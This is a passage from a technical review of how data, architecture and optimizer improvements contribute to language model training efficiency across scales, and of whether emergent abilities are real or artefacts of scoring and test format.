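where g measures how well the direction of the adjustment agrees with the direction that would lower the test loss, and h measures how sharply the test loss curves along the way. When η is tiny, the text with the larger g wins. At ordinary learning rates the second term can outweigh a small difference in g and reverse the order.

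Wang and colleagues therefore suggest ranking training data with small models trained at very low learning rates, even though these rates produce poor models. Across 23 data recipes, they compared the small models' rankings with those from a larger model tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with rates under 0.0001. Much of the apparent failure of small experiments may therefore be a tuning problem. The same problem could affect individual cells in Patel and Han's grid, though it would have to be very large to erase a twelvefold gain.

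The best use of text can depend on model size, so tuning doesn't explain every reversal. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based collection than with 24, but a model with 80 million parameters had a loss 0.139 lower with 24 passes than with 36. In *AutoData*, automated searches found text-selection methods that lowered loss in networks with 8 to 20 layers, but the advantage disappeared at 24 layers.

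### When more compute makes filtering unnecessary

Mohri and colleagues found a more systematic reversal. They drew about 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text. They then trained models of increasing size on each version for many passes and measured their loss on three other text collections.

The unfiltered text was the worst of the six with little compute but the best with the most compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a long run had to repeat the same passages many times, while the unfiltered pool still contained new text. Large models could even benefit from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

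This happened with a fixed supply of raw text. A developer who can collect more pages doesn't have to sacrifice quality to get enough text. But the supply is starting to matter for frontier models. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and one of the filters with pools of up to 10 billion tokens. From the results, they estimated that using the full 240-trillion-token pool would become better than filtering it near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs, so filtering should still help for now. The estimate extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and it leaves out synthetic data, which might keep filtering better beyond 10³⁰ FLOP or even at any scale.

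Patel and Han have the same reservation about their own result. They suspect that small models gain a lot from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can absorb poor text and still learn from the rest. If so, at least the part of the 12.0 gain that comes from strict filtering would shrink as compute grows.

### Whether model improvements add up

On the model side, a developer wants to know whether improvements that helped separately will help together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a transformer with 51.5 million active parameters. Each run used about 300 million tokens from the same text collection and roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Patel and Han's smallest budget.

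Five changes, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 with an odd number of changes: five with one change, ten with three, and one with all five. Each change is then present in eight combinations and absent in eight, and every other change is equally common in both groups. The difference between the two groups' average losses estimates the effect of that change across many different models. Sengupta trained each combination with two seeds and averaged the results:

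| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | −0.098 |
| Muon in place of AdamW for most parameters | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a running memory that replaces attention in six of eight layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate that scales the output of attention | +0.002 |

The first four effects were well outside the margin of error of about 0.004, and each differed by no more than about 0.004 between seeds. The mixture-of-experts model used nearly the same compute as the baseline, but some of its gain may come from extra capacity. It had 161 million parameters in total, about three times as many as the baseline, although it used only about 52 million for each token.

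When Sengupta added the gate to the plain model, the loss fell by 0.019, about as much as extra normalization lowered it on average. A researcher running a conventional ablation would therefore have kept the gate. Across the 16 combinations, however, its average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Sengupta had narrowed other layers to offset the gate's parameters, so the gate might still help if those layers kept their full width.

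Most of the large gains remained when the changes were combined, but some pairs of changes interacted. The gains from Muon and Gated DeltaNet partly overlapped. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without Gated DeltaNet and by 0.038 with it. Extra normalization and mixture-of-experts layers reinforced each other. Normalization lowered the loss by about 0.031 with the expert layers and by only 0.008 without them. Both interactions appeared again with the second seed.

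Because only half the combinations were trained, the estimated interaction between two changes also includes any joint effect of the other three, and training with more seeds can't separate them. The pairwise figures are reliable only if such joint effects are small, and the results for the gate give some reason to doubt this. Sengupta's estimates for the gate and its four pairings predict almost no change when the gate is added to the plain model, but the measured drop was several times the usual variation between runs. Interactions among three or more changes probably contributed to this discrepancy.

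A standard statistical method applied to the first seed alone put the variation between runs at about 0.020, nearly six times what the repeated runs later showed. With that estimate, Sengupta would have dismissed the benefit of extra normalization as noise. Patel and Han's grid has only one run per cell, so its unexplained 12% may include effects of this size.

Sengupta also found a more basic source of false credit, a programming error that let the network use information from the next token while predicting it. The error produced a very low loss until tests exposed the leak.

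### GPT-2's performance for $73

The cost of reaching GPT-2's CORE score fell 600-fold between GPT-2 and nanochat, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. This comparison covers a similar period but has no controls. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000 in total. Nanochat matches GPT-2's score after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73.

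Chip-hours fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of 224, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.6. It is harder to tell how much of the 224 comes from faster chips and how much from a better recipe.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guessed that hardware accounts for a factor of 6, based on a general trend of 30% more computation per dollar each year rather than on these two chips. Cheaper chip-hours account for a factor of 2.6, which leaves a factor of only about 2.3 for the newer chip's greater speed. That may be too low for chips designed years apart, in which case hardware contributed more and the recipe less.

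Byrnes guessed factors of 8 for data and 5 for learning algorithms, not far from Patel and Han's 12.0 and 3.7. The agreement only weakly supports either set of figures, because Byrnes fitted his factors to the total. Nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, and CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, so better data very likely helped. To measure how much, someone could train GPT-2's design on FineWeb-Edu and nanochat's design on OpenWebText, with equal compute.

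### Saving compute and making more compute usable

These experiments measure how much compute a change saves. Patel and Han think model research between 2019 and 2025 contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, and that their gain of 3.7 therefore understates the importance of that research.

Millidge (2026) argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* that smooth scaling laws appear only after researchers have removed whatever would stop a larger network from learning. Query-key normalization is an example. Attention compares tokens by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys, then applies an exponential function to the resulting scores. In larger models the scores vary more widely, and the exponential can magnify them until low-precision arithmetic fails and training becomes unstable. Rescaling the queries and keys prevents this. It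 has little effect on the loss of a small model, so researchers who tested it only at small scale would see almost no benefit.

Sengupta found that mixture-of-experts layers lower the loss at equal compute. They also let developers build networks too large to run in full for every token. Millidge puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixture-of-experts models at about 10 trillion. Other design changes reduce the memory that attention needs for each earlier token, which helped developers extend inputs from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. OLMES questions are short, so OLMES scores would not reflect the benefit of longer inputs.

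Millidge adds that such limits usually begin as small inefficiencies and grow with scale, so removing one may help a large model much more than a small one. The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM fits this pattern.

Better data can also let developers make use of more compute. According to Mohri and colleagues, earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes through the same text. Four passes through OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens come to 36 billion, enough to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, using about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Beyond that compute budget, a developer with only OpenWebText would gain less and less from additional compute. Patel and Han's largest budget was a fortieth of that size, so their experiment measured the benefit of better text but not of having enough of it. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion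 training tokens would have required more than 150 passes through OpenWebText.

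## Whether recipe improvements are worth more at larger scale

Millidge argues that the limits on training grow with model size. If so, a recipe improvement may be worth much more in a large model than in the small one where it was measured. Patel and Han's experiments, for example, used only a tiny fraction of the compute of current frontier runs. Small experiments are enough to measure a gain that is the same at every scale. But if the gain grows with scale, developers need large budgets to get the full benefit, and part of the progress is due to scale and recipe jointly.

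### Constant and growing gains

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls along a nearly straight line as compute grows. Some recipe changes shift the line sideways, which saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Others make the line steeper, which saves a larger proportion as compute grows.

Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) under the old recipe and B·C^(−b) under the new one, where A and B are new constants, unrelated to those in the formula for parameters and tokens. If the old recipe uses compute C, the new recipe reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C₂, for which

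B·C₂^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for C₂ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so 1,000 times more compute multiplies it by about 4. A change that gives a gain of 3 in a small experiment would then give a gain of about 12. If the old recipe has the larger exponent, the gain shrinks with compute and eventually falls below 1.

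C in this formula is the old recipe's compute. We could instead let C be the new recipe's compute and calculate how much the old recipe would need to match it. The exponent of C is then b/a − 1, or 0.25 in the example, so 1,000 times more compute multiplies the gain by 5.6. Both versions describe the same two curves, but their results can differ by a factor of several when we extrapolate the curves far beyond the experiments.

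### Small changes to a small Transformer

In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues report how much compute their 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with different components needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model at that loss is weak and typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
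| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler way to normalize | 1.09 |
| Newer learning rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues found that the combined gain from several recipe improvements was smaller than the product of their separate gains. They built an older-style Transformer by reversing the changes to normalization, the encoding of word order, activation function and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

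The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the gain from the four changes to the Transformer rose to 2.7, which means the changes overlap much less. The gain from the whole path from the LSTM fell to 5.9, even further short of the prediction.

### Why the LSTM falls further behind

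An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, while a Transformer can use every earlier token in its input directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs at many sizes from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and Transformers from 1.6 million to 29 million, all on the same web text with the same tokenizer. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs, then fitted a trend to choose the rate for the full runs.

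They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a line to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward:

| Design | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the fitted curves imply about a 77-fold gain in compute efficiency.

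The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, and so do modern Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 as constant gains. This is a simplification, because even the small difference between slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 would make the gain about 1.7 times as large at 10²² FLOP as at 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### What the Chinchilla correction saved

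The correction to the split between parameters and tokens also grew more valuable with compute, because the model size recommended by the first scaling law gets further from the best size as the budget increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute wasted by this mistake without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct, worked out the loss that the first law's split would reach, and calculated how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss.

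By this calculation, the correction saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Under the first law, that budget would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens.

The actual saving was probably smaller. Gundlach and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants, but the same calculation gives a factor of about 2.4 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later fitted.

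Developers also did not follow the first law exactly. For Gopher's budget, it recommends about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as DeepMind used. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rule many developers used. Their figure is therefore an estimate of how much compute developers would have wasted if they had followed the first law strictly.

### Adding up the gains since 2012

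Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate how much more efficient training became between 2012 and 2023, measured at 2023 compute:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to an older Transformer with the first law's split | 352 | 72% |
| From the first law's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6 | 12% |
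| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. Most of the last row is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies. The total is about a sixth of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models over the same period.

An LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 recipe at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 3,360 times as much compute, and more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the LSTM's curve by more than eight orders of magnitude. It also extends the Transformer's curve by about five.

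If we instead give the LSTM 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and calculate how much compute the 2023 recipe would need to match it, the same curves give a gain of roughly 600. The paper formally defines the gain this way, starting from the old recipe's compute, but its headline figure fits the curves only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the new recipe's compute.

A small error in either slope can also change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the predicted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing the losses at any point in the tested range, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more realistic because the experiments determine the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

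The first version of the paper estimated a gain of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, and the revised curves give about 7,000×. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, so the experiments support that conclusion better than they support any particular multiplier.

### How the reference recipe affects measured progress

When a recipe's gain grows with scale, researchers can appear to keep finding improvements even though developers are only using more compute. Suppose a developer adopts the recipe with an exponent of 0.10 from the earlier example and keeps it while increasing compute 1,000 times. The gain over the old recipe grows by a factor of 5.6, so effective compute grows 5,600 times. Splitting this growth in proportion to logarithms attributes 20% of it to the recipe, although the recipe never changed. If the gain is instead measured against the recipe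 the developer adopted, it stays at 1 and all the growth is attributed to scale.

In a historical example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year, in line with the 4.1-fold annual growth in notable models' budgets. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain of the same models over a dense Transformer stays at the assumed factor of 2.

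Both references are valid, but for different purposes. A historian can use an LSTM as the reference to measure how much more compute the methods of 2012 would need today. As scale increases, the gap between Transformers and LSTMs grows, but a developer who already uses Transformers gains only what the extra compute provides.

Progress looks much slower when compute is fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the paper, in which efficiency grew 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing compute but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower growth came almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers.

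### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

The estimate depends heavily on one baseline, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues used only one layer because two layers did worse at every size they tested. They also turned off dropout, a method of preventing overfitting, after finding that it hurt performance on large amounts of text. These checks make an obvious mistake less likely. But they found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a thorough search for settings at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. When Melis and colleagues carefully tuned an LSTM in 2017, it outperformed designs that had appeared better.

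Text length may also have affected the comparison. Both designs processed passages of 128 tokens, but the LSTM's training procedure, following earlier practice, passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time. This may have kept the LSTM from learning to use distant words, and could have held back the larger LSTMs more than the smaller ones. But 128 tokens may also be too short to show the Transformer's full advantage.

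Later recurrent networks do not share the old LSTM's disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM, with a Transformer based on Llama 2. The 672 training runs used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. At every budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer.

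This comparison has its own biases. Beck and colleagues helped develop xLSTM and trained both designs with settings derived from an xLSTM recipe. Their main tests also used passages of 8,192 tokens, which favours xLSTM because the computation attention needs grows with the square of the passage length. xLSTM's success shows that a recurrent network can compete with Transformers at large scale, but not that a 2012 LSTM would have scaled well, because xLSTM includes many features the older network lacked. The gain of 352 is therefore specific to an old kind of LSTM and is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

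Older evidence supports a difference in scaling slope between LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs when modeling speech sounds. In language modeling, Kaplan and colleagues had already found that Transformers gained more from extra parameters than LSTMs did, because Transformers made better use of long passages.

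In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote that the paper's first version gave considerable support to the idea that gains depend on scale, but he objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from such small models. The way gains change with scale might itself be different at larger scales. He also noted that the paper's estimate of 2.23 times a year was far below his own best guess of 10 times a year, and that the paper did not run experiments on data or post-training.

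The missing experiments on training data could considerably change the division of credit. Gundlach and colleagues judged from other studies that better data had contributed a factor of at most 3, and they left this out of the total of 3,360. Patel and Han estimate a factor of 12. Multiplying the total by 12 would take it above Ho and colleagues' 22,000 if the gain held at large scale, but Mohri and colleagues' work suggests that the benefit of strict filtering shrinks as compute grows.

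### Mixture-of-experts models and optimizers

The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers may be too low for large models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They fitted separate rules for the best learning rate and batch size of dense and mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts advantage grew with compute. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP.

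Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction with a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that was trained on the same text with about seven times the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at that scale. Because they compared only one pair of models at this size, the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller models.

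Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues therefore underestimated how much of past progress depended on scale. Replacing their factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But this would credit 2023 models with designs that came later. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which Forethought also cites, estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and leave the exponent unchanged.

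For optimizers, the evidence from language models favours a gain that stays constant with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found nearly identical exponents of 0.029 to 0.030 at large scale for the optimizers it compared. Qiu and colleagues also found a roughly constant advantage for Muon, Soap and Shampoo, but Wen and colleagues found an advantage that declined with scale.

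*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a different result for a simplified mathematical model, random-feature regression, in which the features are random and fixed and training adjusts only how to combine them. With data resembling natural language in one statistical property, loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of about 0.12 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which adapts each step to the local shape of the loss. Ramani and Jain say it is an open question whether this carries over to large language models.

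### Models that grow during training

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested newer changes in larger models. They divided a Transformer into opening blocks, a core and closing blocks. In some versions the signal passes through the core twice, using either the same parameters both times or separate ones for each pass. Versions with growth start with two passes and switch to four when training is between one-half and four-fifths complete. If each pass has its own parameters, the new passes start as copies of the trained ones.

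Another change, the boundary operator, normalizes the signal and adds back the output of the opening blocks before each pass through the core and before the closing blocks. Chen and colleagues trained each version with about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP on the same web text. Measured against a standard Transformer, the gains were:

| Version | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper network only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
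| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two core passes with separate parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, growing to four passes during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The deeper network had a constant gain, while the gains in the other rows grew. Chen and colleagues suggest that depth explains the growth. In a standard deep Transformer, the signal gets larger through the network, so each later block changes it proportionally less. The boundary operator counteracts this. A deep network also can't make good use of all its blocks early in training, so starting with a shallower one saves compute. Both kinds of waste matter more as budgets grow, because the best models get deeper.

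Chen and colleagues also trained a growing model with a final size of 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted from the smaller models. They estimate a gain of 1.8 at this scale and 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. But they did not train a standard Transformer with the same compute, so the estimate of 1.8 depends on a forecast of how well one would have done.

The large model also matched GPT-3 13B on the CORE benchmarks with roughly a twentieth of the compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that a standard Transformer trained on their data would need only 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the GPT-3 models' CORE scores, so most of the difference has causes other than growing the model. They call the comparison with GPT-3 indicative, since the training data differed and the GPT-3 score is an estimate.

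These gains grow slowly. At the rate in the table, 1,000 times more compute would multiply the gain from the growing model by about 1.3, but it would multiply the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 7, according to Gundlach and colleagues' curves.

Whether the effect was visible depended on tuning. Chen and colleagues fitted the learning rate, tokens per parameter and other settings separately for each version. When they instead used the standard Transformer's settings to train the version with only the boundary operator, that version lost its advantage in slope. Unsuitable settings may likewise have distorted the LSTM's curve.

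Recursion, which reuses the core's parameters on each pass, did not improve the slope when fresh text was plentiful. It required a roughly constant amount of extra compute compared with giving each pass its own parameters. But when Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on only 100 million tokens, the best number of core passes rose from about 1 to 7 as compute grew. Adding passes took 2.2 times less compute to reach the best loss of a carefully tuned larger model, apparently because it deepened the network without adding parameters that could overfit. The value of recursion therefore depends on the amount of available text as well as on compute.

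### Whether research followed scale

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) regard Gundlach and colleagues' evidence for scale dependence as conclusive, a stronger judgement than Ho's, but they question what follows from it. In an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they suggest that even if most past improvements worked best at large scale, researchers might have found different ones had compute stayed constant.

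To show what extreme scale dependence would look like, they use the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 does nothing until T grows too. If AI development worked like this, better algorithms would eventually stop helping without more compute.

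But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers have little reason to look for algorithms that need more compute than anyone has, and no way to test them. Developers expected their budgets to grow, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger runs. If their budgets had been fixed, they might have put the same effort into improving small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the 88% share partly reflects what researchers were looking for.

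Larger experiments also make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. Forethought observes that even a badly implemented Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, while researchers could miss a smaller advantage when comparing against a well-tuned baseline. Large developers also discard methods that stop working as models grow. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large.

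This objection is weaker for the Transformer, the largest item in the total. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it already gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets, so researchers had good reason to adopt it without expecting much larger runs. The case for progress with fixed compute is stronger for data and smaller refinements. For example, better data and software helped make nanochat much cheaper to train than GPT-2, though both are Transformers.

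## Abilities said to appear only in large models

In 2022, researchers had a list of dozens of abilities that seemed to appear only in models above a certain size, whatever the training recipe. If that were true of an ability, no improvement in data or design could give it to a smaller model.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Small GPT-3 models scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several powers of ten. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² training FLOP) for GPT-3, and at 68 billion (about 10²³ FLOP) for LaMDA, a family of Google models.

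The two thresholds differ by a factor of about five in compute, though the gaps between model sizes are too wide to locate either one precisely. Wei and colleagues did not claim that thresholds are fixed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did about as well as guessing, while Google's PaLM with 62 billion did better, despite using less training compute. PaLM's training text included more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its numbers were split into single digits. Nobody trained the additional models needed to determine which of these differences mattered.

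### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability pᴸ. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, this gives:

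| Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The score for whole answers rises by only 3 points when the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.69, but more than doubles when the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.05, a drop one-third as large. The weakest model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, although it already gets nearly a third of the digits right.

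Errors in real answers are not independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic closely followed the pattern expected if they were. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped with model size when they scored whole answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correction. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance.

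On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which require either an exact match with the right answer or the right choice from a list. Many tests use these scores, so that count alone is weak evidence that the scoring causes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better test by rescoring multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

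This argument concerns only how suddenly an ability appears, and small models are still worse at arithmetic than large ones. Scale and recipe changes can both produce the effect, since anything that lowers the loss raises the per-digit accuracy p. This makes credit easy to misplace. If a model already gets 80% of digits right, a modest change of any kind can look like a breakthrough, and observers will credit whatever the developer changed last.

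Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the metric argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this view. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Scores on eight of their 12 tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, which consists of exam questions in English, a set of exam questions in Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when they scored the two exam tests by the probability of the correct option or by the Brier score.

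The Brier score can mislead here because it can also improve when a model only becomes less confident. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5 (lower is better). If it learns to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, though its answers would still be no better than guesses. Du and colleagues found this kind of improvement before the threshold, but no score better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve therefore doesn't prove that an ability was growing all along.

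### Practice with the kind of question on the test

The jump on MMLU may be real but have little to do with knowledge. To answer in the usual format, a model must read four lettered options and reply with a letter, which is an unusual task for a network trained mostly on web pages. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much scores depend on practice with such questions. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer text or choosing data by its effect on benchmarks. The definition excludes training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

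Developers rarely publish how much they trained their models on questions like those in the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same large amount of such training before testing it. They fine-tuned 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, for three passes over the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens). For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Models that had already had more of this training should gain less from the fine-tuning.

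They then fitted a formula in which accuracy stays at chance up to some level of pretraining compute and rises with the logarithm of compute after that. They included a term to measure the advantage of models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such training practices. Before the added practice, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models with the same compute. Afterwards, the difference was half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

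The apparent threshold also moved. Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured where MMLU scores began to rise above chance at several stages of the practice:

| Practice questions | Pretraining compute at which MMLU scores leave chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

After practice on 64,000 questions, the apparent minimum compute for MMLU fell by a factor of 23, from near that of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to near that of the 410-million-parameter one. For the smaller model, this practice takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in pretraining. Most of the apparent minimum scale was therefore due to too little practice. Scale still played a large role. After the practice, a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation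 in the older models' scores, up from 63%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to only some copies of the older models, those copies outscored the rest by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as newer models had outscored older ones. They also changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions). These tests are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and in that format newer models had almost no lead. When the questions were changed to lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked test answers can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format. Removing the letters from MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead and made scores rise more smoothly with compute. With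 the letters, the jump in performance remained even under the Brier score, as Du and colleagues had found.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (June 2026) shows the effect of test format within a single training run. The model became competent at completing a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, at answering open questions after 85,000, and at multiple choice after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and judging whether a statement was true took longer still. Two researchers using different formats could therefore differ by a factor of more than twelve on when the model acquired the same kind of knowledge.

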